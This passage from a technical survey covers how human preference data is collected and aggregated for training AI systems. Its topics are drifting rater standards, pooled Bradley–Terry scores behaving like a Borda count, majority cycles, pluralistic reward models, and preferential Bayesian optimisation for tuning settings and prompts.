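A person's standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two unnamed language models and can also vote that both are bad. They describe that vote with a threshold *r*:

$$\text{both bad if } \max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

Here $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the voter's estimates of the two replies' quality. If $q_a$ is 5, $q_b$ is 4 and the threshold is 4, the voter picks the first reply. If the threshold rises to 6, the voter rejects both, although the first is still better.

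To separate changes in people's judgements from changes in the models, the researchers used only models whose versions stayed fixed, such as dated releases and models with published weights. They followed each pair over time, using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and, for the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

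A change in who votes could have produced this rise, so the researchers also compared voters with themselves:

| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all voters | 1.71 points |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 points |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

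Existing voters became harsher, and newcomers arrived with higher standards than earlier newcomers had. Seeing a strong model in the previous vote did not make the next verdict harsher, so the change probably happened gradually as people got used to better AI. The rise in standards remained after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts and for changes to the website. But the records contain no text, so prompts may have become harder in ways that these controls missed. The researchers identified voters by network address, which more than one person can share. They also can't tell whether people demanded better replies or noticed more flaws.

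Comparisons were steadier. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points a month. In 2023, with far fewer votes, that share fell by as much as 9.4 points before partly recovering. The evidence for stable comparisons therefore covers about seven months, and a stable average could hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

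When people compare two replies, they can judge each against the other, but a thumbs up or a vote of "both are bad" depends on a standard in the person's head, which can change over time. The zero point that ratings add is useful, but developers need to record when it was measured. Chen and colleagues show that developers can correct for much of the change. For each of 18 models, the researchers estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

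### Clearer answers or more obedient annotators?

The best argument for the approach of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is that if every question influences people, a developer may as well choose one whose answers are easy to interpret. A precise question tells people what "better" means, so the learning system doesn't have to infer their definition, as it would with a neutral question. The researchers also suggest collecting answers to different questions about the same clips. With a lottery, for example, answers about partial return show that winning is better than losing, while answers about regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

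Trained annotators may learn to give answers that fit the model when they should be correcting it. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), participants trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2, against 6.3 for those trained in regret. Many in the partial return group were therefore applying a rule they often thought was wrong. This did little harm in the game, because the researchers had set the goal and could check the result. But nobody can write down the full goal for a helpful chatbot. If the developer's rule leaves something out, well-trained annotators will leave it out too, and their answers will fit the model better as a result.

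It therefore seems reasonable to tell annotators which question they are answering, such as whether to judge the result or the decision, but risky to teach them how to weigh everything that matters. The two are not always easy to separate, since Christiano and colleagues told annotators to judge the one-legged robot first by its movement to the right, which both defined the question and told them what to weigh most. Annotators may also adjust their answers without being told to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people answered differently when they believed their answers would train an AI system.

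### Checks that would separate the two views

Developers can test for the influence of a question by repeating some queries exactly and changing others in ways that shouldn't matter.

| Repeated query | If answers contain only noise | If the question also shapes them |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, after a delay | Some answers change, in both directions | The same |
| Same candidates with the sides swapped | Each candidate wins as often as before | The favoured side wins more often |
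| Same candidates, equivalent wording | Each candidate wins as often as before | Many people's choices shift in the same direction |

Repeating a question unchanged can't distinguish between the two views, but it shows how much noise to expect in the other checks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that annotators gave stable answers when asked again after a delay with the sides swapped. But they were judging how similar two replies were, and stable judgements of similarity don't guarantee stable preferences.

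Counting how many people change their answers is a weak way to detect the effect of wording. Suppose a reply wins with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another. People then give matching answers less often across the two wordings than within each wording, but only by $(p-q)^2$. If the wording raises the reply's win rate from 55% to 65%, agreement falls by one percentage point. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 39,000 repeated queries of each kind (same wording and different wording), while detecting the change in win rate would take only about 370 independent answers per wording.

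Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also suggest using 15 to 20 repeats to score each annotator's reliability, but that is too few. Someone who would repeat their answer 70% of the time in the long run could easily score from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats. A few repeats per annotator are better for measuring the noise in a whole dataset than for deciding which annotators to exclude.

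Stable answers can still miss what people want. An annotator who always picks the longer reply, for example, would give the same answer each time a comparison was repeated. To find out which wording of a question serves people better, a developer could train one system on the answers to each wording, then let a new group use both systems for a few weeks and choose which to keep.

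## Can one score stand for people who disagree?

Annotators can give careful, stable answers and still disagree because they want different things. When a developer fits one Bradley–Terry model to all their answers, a 60–40 split looks like one typical person wavering, even though it could come from two groups of people who are each certain of their choice.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them in the order B, C, A. The developer asks about every pair equally often and fits one score per reply.

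| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first reply | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both B and C 60 to 40, but B beats C every time. B's shares of wins therefore add up to 1.4 (0.4 against A and 1 against C), compared with 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C. The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so B comes first even though most people prefer A to B.

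Training can turn this small lead into a large one. If the starting model writes the three replies equally often, the ideal trained model with τ = 1 writes B 51% of the time and A 38%. With a weaker penalty, τ = 0.1, it writes B over 95% of the time.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with five people and three colours, and calls the result counterintuitive. A would come first if A and B were the only options, but adding C puts B on top, even though nobody prefers C to B.

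B is still a defensible choice because everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. If each person's favourite is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0, A is worth 0.6 on average. B is worth more than that if A's supporters value B at more than a third, but the votes don't show whether they do.

### The Borda count

Ranking candidates by their total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled Bradley–Terry fits follow this rule whenever answers depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

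Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in any score no longer reduces the loss, which requires

$$\text{share of comparisons that } i \text{ wins} = \text{average of } \sigma(s_i - s_j) \text{ over its rivals } j$$

The right-hand side rises with $s_i$, so a candidate with a larger share of wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited answers, gives each candidate a separate score, and draws the two members of each pair independently.

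The choice of pairs therefore affects the result. The preferences are the same in every row of this table:

| Comparisons of A–B, A–C and B–C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 400, 100, 100 | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 100, 100, 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about A and B more often eventually puts A first. In the last row, B and C tie because nobody compared them, although everyone prefers B to C.

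Near-copies have a similar effect. Suppose the language model writes four versions of A, and people are evenly split between any two of them. If every pair of replies is compared equally often, each version of A has 2.7 wins and B has 2.6, so A leads. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each reply by how much of the space of possible replies is closer to it than to any other reply, so that near-copies share their weight. The developer must then choose how to measure the distance between two replies.

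According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the example, A would then come first because it won two contests and B won one. But the data would no longer show that B's win over C was unanimous and A's wins were not.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also rewards insincere answers. If a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 1.2, equal to A's, and any further false answers would put A first.

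### When no candidate wins

In the example, a majority at least has a clear favourite. Now suppose 40% of annotators rank the replies A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in 1785.

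Different voting rules give different winners here. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains Ranked Pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in a cycle like this one. That is C's win over A, so the order is A, B, C. The Bradley–Terry fit puts B first because B has 1.10 wins to A's 1.05. If the three groups were the same size, as in the textbook version of the paradox, the fit would give all three replies the same score and predict 50% for every pair, and a developer who saw only the scores would think that people had no preference.

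Researchers disagree about how much cycles matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. But more annotators alone can't be enough. With three replies and all six rankings equally likely, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9%, and it approaches certainty only if the number of replies grows too. Language models can write endless replies, so cycles surely exist somewhere. Real preferences are less random than this calculation assumes, though, and a cycle among three poor replies does no harm.

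### What pooling can cost on average

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 50 points better for the other 20%. The answer improves by 9.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons with an answer that omits the information, so training on those comparisons would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

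Pooling doesn't always go wrong in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit orders candidates by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every candidate (plus a mild technical condition). Ordinary noise may behave like this, but opinions about Pell Grants don't, because they vary far more than opinions about, say, a reminder to proofread an essay. They also prove that, without such an assumption, no fixed rule can always recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons, however many there are.

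Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They assume that each person gives every reply *i* a value $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and follows a Bradley–Terry model, preferring reply *i* to reply *j* with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_i - u_j))$. A larger β means more consistent choices. If people pick a worthless reply (value 0) over a perfect one (value 1) 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

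With that β, suppose 19% of people value reply A at 1 and all other replies at 0, while 81% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. When A is compared with another reply, the minority nearly always picks A and the majority picks the other reply only somewhat more often than A, so every comparison comes out close to 50–50. Yet A is worth 0.19 on average and each other reply about 0.08. If each person answers a single query, no method can identify A from the answers.

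Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case. When each person makes one comparison and there are many candidates, no method can guarantee less than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For β = 4.6 this is about 2.3, so people may get less than half the value they could have had. The Borda count guarantees at most the square of this number, about 5.5.

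The guarantee gets much weaker when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it does in practice. In one example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all the comparisons involve a reply that the starting model almost never writes. Those comparisons dominate the fit, which scores the two replies that the model does write inaccurately, and the loss can grow exponentially with β. But these are worst cases, and this one requires the compared replies to differ greatly from the model's usual output. Developers often compare replies that the model itself wrote, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be in that case.

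### Scores that overrule everybody

In the Borda result, each reply has its own score, so a reply that everyone prefers to another always ranks higher. A reward model instead scores replies by features they share, so it may not rank the preferred reply higher.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They considered two axioms, which are properties that a fair voting rule should have. **Pareto optimality** requires the scores to put one reply above another if every annotator does. **Pairwise majority consistency** requires the scores to follow the majority on every pair, if some weighted sum can do so. Ge and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses can violate both axioms, even when every annotator ranks all the replies.

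A version of their construction shows how. Suppose each reply is described by its detail and warmth, with a long reply at (2, 1), a medium one at (1, 1) and a short one at (0, 0). Of the annotators, 60% like detail and care even more about warmth, while 40% want as little detail as possible and ignore warmth. The fit gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of zero, because detail alone explains the votes as well as any score can. Now add a near-copy of each reply, with the short reply's copy very slightly less detailed and slightly warmer. Everyone prefers this copy to the original, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. It still scores lower than the original, because only detail affects the score.

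Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers only the candidates that a weighted sum can place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and it picks the one that wins the most majority contests. Applying the rule requires knowing the majority's choice on every pair and which choices were unanimous. The rule also assumes that a weighted sum can describe each annotator's ranking.

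Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, dropped that last assumption and looked for weights that break the axioms as little as possible. On a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator, their method produced 16% fewer violations than the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. They also report that later work extended the impossibility result from weighted sums to polynomials, but found that unanimous preferences are still respected if the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly.

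These results show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Unanimous annotators are rare, and the fixed-feature model is a simplification because many reward models learn their features during training. In practice, if the comparisons rarely vary warmth separately from detail, the reward model may learn the wrong value for warmth even when all the annotators agree about it.

### Alternatives to one pooled score

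The alternatives differ in what they would do with the 60–40 example and in the answers they require.

| Approach | Reply chosen in the 60–40 example | What it needs from annotators |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled score | B | Comparisons from anyone |
| A distribution of scores | A on average, B if the developer is cautious | Comparisons from anyone, over many different pairs |
| Scores for groups or persons | A for 60% of people, B for 40% | Several answers from each identifiable person |
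| A game between policies | A | Direct comparisons of many pairs, from anyone |

**Distributions.** Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a mean μ and a spread *d* for each reply instead of a single number:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{d_i^2 + d_j^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's general law without the correlation, except that the spread now covers differences between people as well as momentary impressions. It can describe the 60–40 example almost exactly. If A has a mean of 2.5 and a spread of 10, and B and C have means of 0.2 and −0.2 with spreads of 0.1, then A wins 59% of comparisons with B and 61% with C, and B nearly always beats C. A has the highest mean, but the developer can see from its large spread that some people may hate it.

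They tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where the hidden context was whether the worker had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. Their measure *r*² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. When they mixed the two without labels, it was only 0.53, so the method detected the conflict from the comparisons alone.

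They also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply above a safe one in 25% of cases. A second version of their method, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of score levels, made the same mistake in 32% of cases when they used its average score. When they instead judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the ordinary model's. Predicting the distribution therefore helped only when they used it cautiously. A distribution also doesn't show who dislikes a reply or what they would prefer.

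If 60% of people want A and 40% want B, a developer can train two reward models and give each group what it likes. To find the groups, the developer needs to know which answers came from the same person. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) shows why, using an example with six candidates, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of people rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in reverse. A second population has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. For every pair of candidates, the percentage of people who prefer each one is the same in both populations, so pooled comparisons can't tell the populations apart. Yet offering people *a*, *b* and *c* gives everyone in the second population their favourite, and gives 40% of the first population their three worst options.

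Halpern and colleagues cite results that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mixture of tastes in a population, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split between two strongly opposed camps. Two answers are too few to learn much about an individual, so personalised methods describe everyone with a few shared components and estimate each person's mix from a handful of answers. Even with good data, these mixtures are "notoriously difficult to analyze", as Fang and colleagues put it. Personalisation can also reinforce what people already believe, and it doesn't help when everyone has to share one result.

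Haghtalab and colleagues propose a fairness condition for a shared shortlist of *k* candidates. For any candidate left off the list, at most a fraction 1/*k* of people should prefer that candidate to every candidate on it. The list *a*, *b*, *c* fails in the first population because 40% prefer *f* to all three, and the limit is 33%. The researchers' method satisfies the condition to within a constant factor, and the number of comparisons it needs from each person grows roughly in proportion to *k*.

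Nash learning from human feedback uses head-to-head results instead of scores. Two copies of the language model play a game in which each writes a reply, and the copy whose reply people are more likely to prefer wins. The goal of training is a policy (a rule for how often to write each reply) that no other policy beats more than half the time.

In the 60–40 example, this policy always writes A. In the cycle with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, it writes A 50% of the time, C 30% and B only 20%, although the Bradley–Terry fit ranked B first. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion possible with one comparison per person. The guarantee holds no matter how unevenly the developer samples the pairs, as long as every pair gets enough answers. It also holds when training has to stay close to the starting model.

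Annotators can stay anonymous and answer only once, but the developer has to predict the result of every pairing instead of fitting one score per reply. The policy that always writes A also gives 40% of people their last choice. The game uses the same votes as the pooled score, so its result doesn't change when a minority cares much more than the majority.

### The case for one score

Developers have good reasons to start with a single score. It uses every comparison from every annotator, works for new users they know nothing about, and lets them compare two replies that no annotator compared. It also predicts people's choices well. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of new annotators almost as often as annotators agreed with one another, so a method that ignores who is answering could improve on it only slightly.

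*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, makes the practical case for using a single score. Its developers accept that human preferences are partly circular and use the Bradley–Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for them. Their pipeline looks for cycles and near-ties in the data and corrects them or gives them less weight. This makes sense if a cycle comes from careless answers, but it removes real information if the cycle comes from three groups with different tastes.

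People who lean towards the same order can also disagree, because some follow it much more reliably than others. Zhang and Chen (2025) assume this kind of difference in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*. Their method looks for the ranking that agrees with as many individual judgements as possible. In simulations with such differences and uneven sampling, it did much better than existing methods, and it remained competitive when the Bradley–Terry model was correct. So a single order can serve a varied population, even where fitting the Bradley–Terry model is a poor way to find it. Their assumption fails in the 60–40 example, because the two groups lean in opposite directions on A.

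However, a score can predict most choices correctly and still rank the wrong reply first. In the 60–40 example, the order B, A, C correctly predicts 67% of choices, even though B loses to A 60–40. The best single order, A, B, C, predicts only 73%, so a developer could easily accept 67% without noticing the error.

### Data that would reveal a failure

The simplest check is to collect many answers on a few important pairs and compare them with the fit's predictions. In the example, the fit predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, while the true figure is 40%. With 100 independent answers, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a gap of 18 points would usually stand out. Most reward-model datasets have too few answers per pair for this check.

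A mismatch shows that the score is wrong but not why. To find out whether people disagree or merely waver, the developer needs several answers from the same person:

| Result for one person | If everybody wavers 60–40 | If 60% and 40% have settled tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer when asked twice about A and B | 52% | 100% |
| Prefers A to B and also A to C | 36% | 60% |

Real data will fall somewhere in between. The second row is more useful, because people may remember their first answer to a repeated question.

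The developer can then train one reward model on everybody's answers and another that also takes each person's earlier answers as input, and compare their predictions on new queries. The comparison should be made separately for each group, since an improvement for 10% of users barely moves the average. If the second model is no better for any sizeable group, there is little reason to give up the single score. None of these checks measures how much worse off the losing side is. For a case like the Pell Grants, the developer also has to ask people how much the information matters to them, or find out what happened to those who didn't get the information.

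## Which questions find a good candidate fastest?

Disagreement between people matters less when one person is looking for something that suits them, such as the right colours for a photograph, because only their taste counts. They might answer fifty questions before losing patience, but five sliders with 100 positions each allow ten billion settings, so a search program has to choose its questions well.

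Most tests of such programs use simulated answers, usually with some random mistakes. All the results below come from such simulations, up to the part on tests with real people.

### Breeding candidates

Interactive evolution is the simplest approach. The program shows perhaps nine versions of the photograph, and the person picks the two they like best. These become the parents of the next nine. Suppose one parent has brightness 30 and contrast 70, and the other has brightness 50 and contrast 40. A child takes each setting from one parent at random, say brightness 30 and contrast 40, and the program changes both slightly, to 33 and 38. The person picks new parents from the children, and the process repeats. Richard Dawkins bred branching figures on a computer screen in a similar way in the 1980s.

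The method needs no statistical model and works for anything the program can mix and vary. But it uses only the choices made in the current generation, so random changes can bring dark versions back in the tenth round even if the person rejected every one in the first. The person also has to look at 180 pictures over twenty generations of nine pictures each.

### Duels and regret

Dueling bandits are a family of methods that try two options at a time and keep a record of all the results. (The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines.) The usual measure of success is regret, which counts how much worse the displayed options were than the best one. If *b* is the best option and the program shows *i* and *j*, the regret for that round is

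$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(P(b \text{ beats } i) - \tfrac12\big) + \big(P(b \text{ beats } j) - \tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

If the best option would beat *i* 73% of the time and *j* 88% of the time, the regret from comparing *i* and *j* is (0.23 + 0.38)/2, or about 0.31. It is zero only when both options are as good as the best. This measure suits a music service, whose users have to listen to every bad suggestion. It suits photo editing less well, because someone adjusting a photograph cares only about the final version. The definition also assumes that one option beats all the others, which is not true if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

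*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical rule for choosing which two options to compare. A reward model, retrained after each answer, predicts a score for each option. The program first picks the option with the highest predicted score, then the one with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose A has a predicted score of 2, B has 1.5 with a bonus of 0.2, and C has 1 with a bonus of 1. The program shows A and C, because C (upper bound 2) could be as good as A, and B (upper bound 1.7) probably isn't.

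Verma and colleagues prove that the gap between the best option and the one their program recommends shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of answers. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many answers.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

A slider has a structure that a list of unrelated options lacks, because neighbouring positions look alike. Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses this. It describes the latent scores with a Gaussian process, a model in which the scores of all settings follow a joint normal distribution and similar settings have correlated scores. Each answer therefore also changes the estimates for settings nobody has seen. The search runs as follows:

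1. Start with an expected score for every setting, the uncertainty of each score, and the correlations between them.
2. For each possible pair, calculate how useful the answer would be, and show the person the most useful pair.
3. Record which one the person prefers.
4. Update the expected scores, uncertainties and correlations.
5. Return to step 2 until the person has had enough, then recommend the setting with the highest expected score.

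The update in step 4 has no simple exact form after many answers, so programs approximate it. For a single further answer, however, Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula for the new expected scores. They use Thurstone's bell curve in place of the logistic function and measure scores in units of the noise, so $x_1$ beats $x_2$ with probability $\Phi(f(x_1) - f(x_2))$. If $x_1$ wins, the expected score $\mu(x)$ of any setting *x* becomes

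$$\mu(x) + \frac{\varphi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[f(x),\, f(x_1) - f(x_2)]}{\sqrt{v + 1}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\mu(x_1) - \mu(x_2)}{\sqrt{v+1}}$$

Here *v* is the variance of the gap between the two scores and φ is the height of the bell curve. The first fraction is larger when the answer was unexpected. The covariance is positive for settings that resemble the winner, so their scores go up, and negative for those that resemble the loser, so their scores go down.

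Wu and Gardner use the formula to compute the **knowledge gradient**, a rule for step 2. It measures how much the highest expected score should rise after the next answer:

$$P(x_1 \text{ wins}) \cdot \max_x \mu(x \mid x_1 \text{ wins}) + P(x_2 \text{ wins}) \cdot \max_x \mu(x \mid x_2 \text{ wins}) - \max_x \mu(x)$$

### Three queries on one slider

For example, a brightness slider might have five positions: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each position's score starts with an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between scores is 0.8 for neighbouring positions, 0.4 for positions two steps apart, 0.1 for three steps and 0 for four. The person's favourite brightness is near 70, but the program isn't given this information. After each answer, the program approximates the updated distribution of the scores with a normal distribution.

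| | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 100 beats 0 | −1.06 | −0.74 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| After 50 beats 100 | −0.82 | 0.31 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.40 |
| After 100 beats 25 | −1.26 | −0.21 | 1.10 | 1.44 | 0.83 |

The first query compares the two ends, because that pair has the largest knowledge gradient. Their scores each have a variance of 4 and are uncorrelated, so *v* is 8 and the square root in the formula is 3. The person picks position 100. Its score has a covariance of 4 with the gap, and the first fraction in the formula is 0.80, so its expected score rises to 0.80 × 4/3, or 1.06. The score at position 75 has a covariance of 2.8, so its expected value rises to 0.74, although the person hasn't seen that position.

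For the second query, the best pair is 50 and 100. The program gives 100 a 69% chance of winning. The highest expected score would rise to 1.37 if 100 wins and to 1.26 if 50 wins. The average, weighted by probability, is 1.33, a rise of 0.27. The person picks 50, which shows that brighter is not always better.

In the third query, the program shows positions 25 and 100, although the two it rates highest are 50 and 75. The likely peak lies between 25 and 100, so the answer indicates which of them the peak is closer to. The person picks 100, which puts 75 in the lead, so the program would now recommend a position it has never shown.

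### Why the most uncertain pair can be a waste

Asking about the pair with the most uncertain gap may not help find a good candidate, as the slider shows. After the first answer, the gap between 0 and 75 and the gap between 25 and 100 tie as the most uncertain. Yet the expected gain from comparing 0 with 75 is zero, because 100 remains the best guess whichever of them wins. Choosing the pair whose answer is hardest to predict isn't reliable either. The program gives the favourite a 58% chance both for 75 against 100 and for 0 against 25, but the first question would raise the highest expected score by 0.24 and the second by only 0.04, since the second mostly helps rank two poor settings.

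Other uncertain pairs are too hard for a person to answer. Somebody who compares brightness 70 with 71 is practically tossing a coin, and the answer contains almost no information, however close the two are to the peak. A rule that ignores this can ask many such questions. The **expected utility of the best option**, or EUBO, is a popular rule that picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected score. Wu and Gardner explain that it matches the knowledge gradient if people never make mistakes. With two answers in, the rules would choose different pairs on the slider:

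| Rule | Pair it would show next | Expected rise in the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain gap | 0 and 75 | 0.05 |
| EUBO | 50 and 75 | 0.15 |
| Knowledge gradient | 25 and 100 | 0.18 |

The knowledge gradient necessarily scores highest in the table's last column, because that column shows the quantity it maximises. With EUBO, the person sees better pictures during the search, an advantage the table doesn't show.

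Wu and Gardner compared the rules on six artificial functions with two to seven settings, using 100 queries after a random start. They added enough noise that the simulated user chose wrongly between very good candidates 10% of the time. The knowledge gradient came closest to the best setting on five of the six functions, and it remained competitive when they raised the error rate to 30%. Expected improvement, a standard rule for numerical measurements, did about as well as EUBO even though they had not adapted it to comparisons. So the choice among sensible rules may matter less than having a model at all.

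They also describe a case in which their rule, the knowledge gradient, lost to EUBO. On a function with two settings and error-free answers, EUBO chose pairs close to the estimated peak, while the knowledge gradient chose pairs around it. After 50 queries, EUBO was 0.0182 below the best possible score and the knowledge gradient was 0.0191 below, a tiny difference. The knowledge gradient was set up for noisy answers, so it avoided close comparisons that this simulated user could have answered perfectly.

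The designer must also decide whether both candidates in a pair should be new. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, tested three options on artificial functions, with the same number of experiments for each. Comparing one new candidate with the best so far gave an average performance of 0.87, on a scale where higher is better. Showing two new candidates gave 0.85, and comparing each candidate with the previous one gave 0.84. These differences are small compared with the variation between functions. Comparing with the best also needs only one new experiment per answer, which matters if each experiment is a robot's flight. However, the person has to remember the best candidate or see it again.

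Their main proposal deals with candidates that fail outright. If a robot crashes, or the person hates the result, the program records that setting as worse than every setting that has not crashed, so one report can add many comparisons. In the tests with one new candidate per comparison, this cut the share of crashes from 30% to 11% without slowing the search.

### Following a ranking uphill

A Gaussian process needs more answers as the number of settings grows. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) introduced ZO-RankSGD, a method that estimates only which direction raises the score, without mapping all the scores.

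The program starts from the current setting and makes *m* copies, each with a small random change $\xi_i$. The person ranks the best *k* of them. For every pair whose order this settles, the program takes the change that produced the better copy and subtracts the change that produced the worse one. The average of these differences is the direction to move:

$$g = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i \succ j) \in E} (\xi_i - \xi_j)$$

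where *E* is the set of settled pairs. Suppose there are two sliders and three copies. The best copy came from the change (1, 0), the next from (0, 1) and the worst from (−1, −1). The three differences are (1, −1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their average is (1.33, 0.67). The program therefore raises both sliders, the first by twice as much as the second. To decide how far to go, it can show the current setting and several steps of different lengths in that direction, and the person picks the best. If they pick the current setting, the step brought no improvement.

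How many copies the person ranks matters more than how many they see. In the tests, ranking 10 copies worked better than picking the best of 100, even though it settles 45 pairs rather than 99. The 99 pairs all contain the same winner, so their errors are related and don't average out. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, this part of the error shrinks only when the person ranks more copies (a larger *k*).

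Smaller random changes give a more accurate direction, but if they are too small, people can't tell the copies apart. Tang and colleagues advise using the smallest changes that still let people see the difference.

With 100 settings and error-free rankings, ZO-RankSGD did about as well as a similar method that received exact scores. It did better than a method that learned from pairs when both could try the same number of points per round. On three simulated robot tasks, where each query was a ranking of five runs, it clearly beat CMA-ES, which is related to interactive evolution and moves a group of candidates towards the highest-ranked ones.

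### Local methods from 2026

Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, combine the two ideas. Their three methods keep the Gaussian process but search only near a promising setting:

- **GIPBO** asks the questions that best reveal the slope at the current setting, then takes a step of fixed length uphill.
- **PrefSQP** also estimates how the slope changes, which lets it jump towards the place where the hill should peak. It then looks for the best point along that line.
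- **TuRPBO** searches inside a box around the best setting so far. The box grows after several wins in a row and shrinks after several losses.

These local methods did best with many settings and with scores that change sharply over short distances. On smooth functions, and with few settings, methods that search everywhere were as good or better. A local method can get stuck at a local maximum if it starts in the wrong place. TuRPBO was the most reliable of the three because its box starts out large. GIPBO was slow, taking over four hours on a test with 32 settings, compared with about nine minutes for each of the other two.

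In two simulated walking tasks with 33 and 102 settings, the three local methods started from the best of many random attempts. TuRPBO then produced the best final results, and all three avoided many bad attempts. They were less dependable without the good start. The larger task used 1,020 further queries, though, far more than most people would answer. The practical lesson for a person is to start with settings that already work and improve them.

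### Searching for a prompt

The same methods can search for a good wording of an instruction to a language model. In *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write many candidate instructions from a few examples of a task. Their program converts each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In each round, it chooses two instructions by the same kind of rule that Verma and colleagues used, and the user compares one reply generated with each. A small reward model learns from these comparisons.

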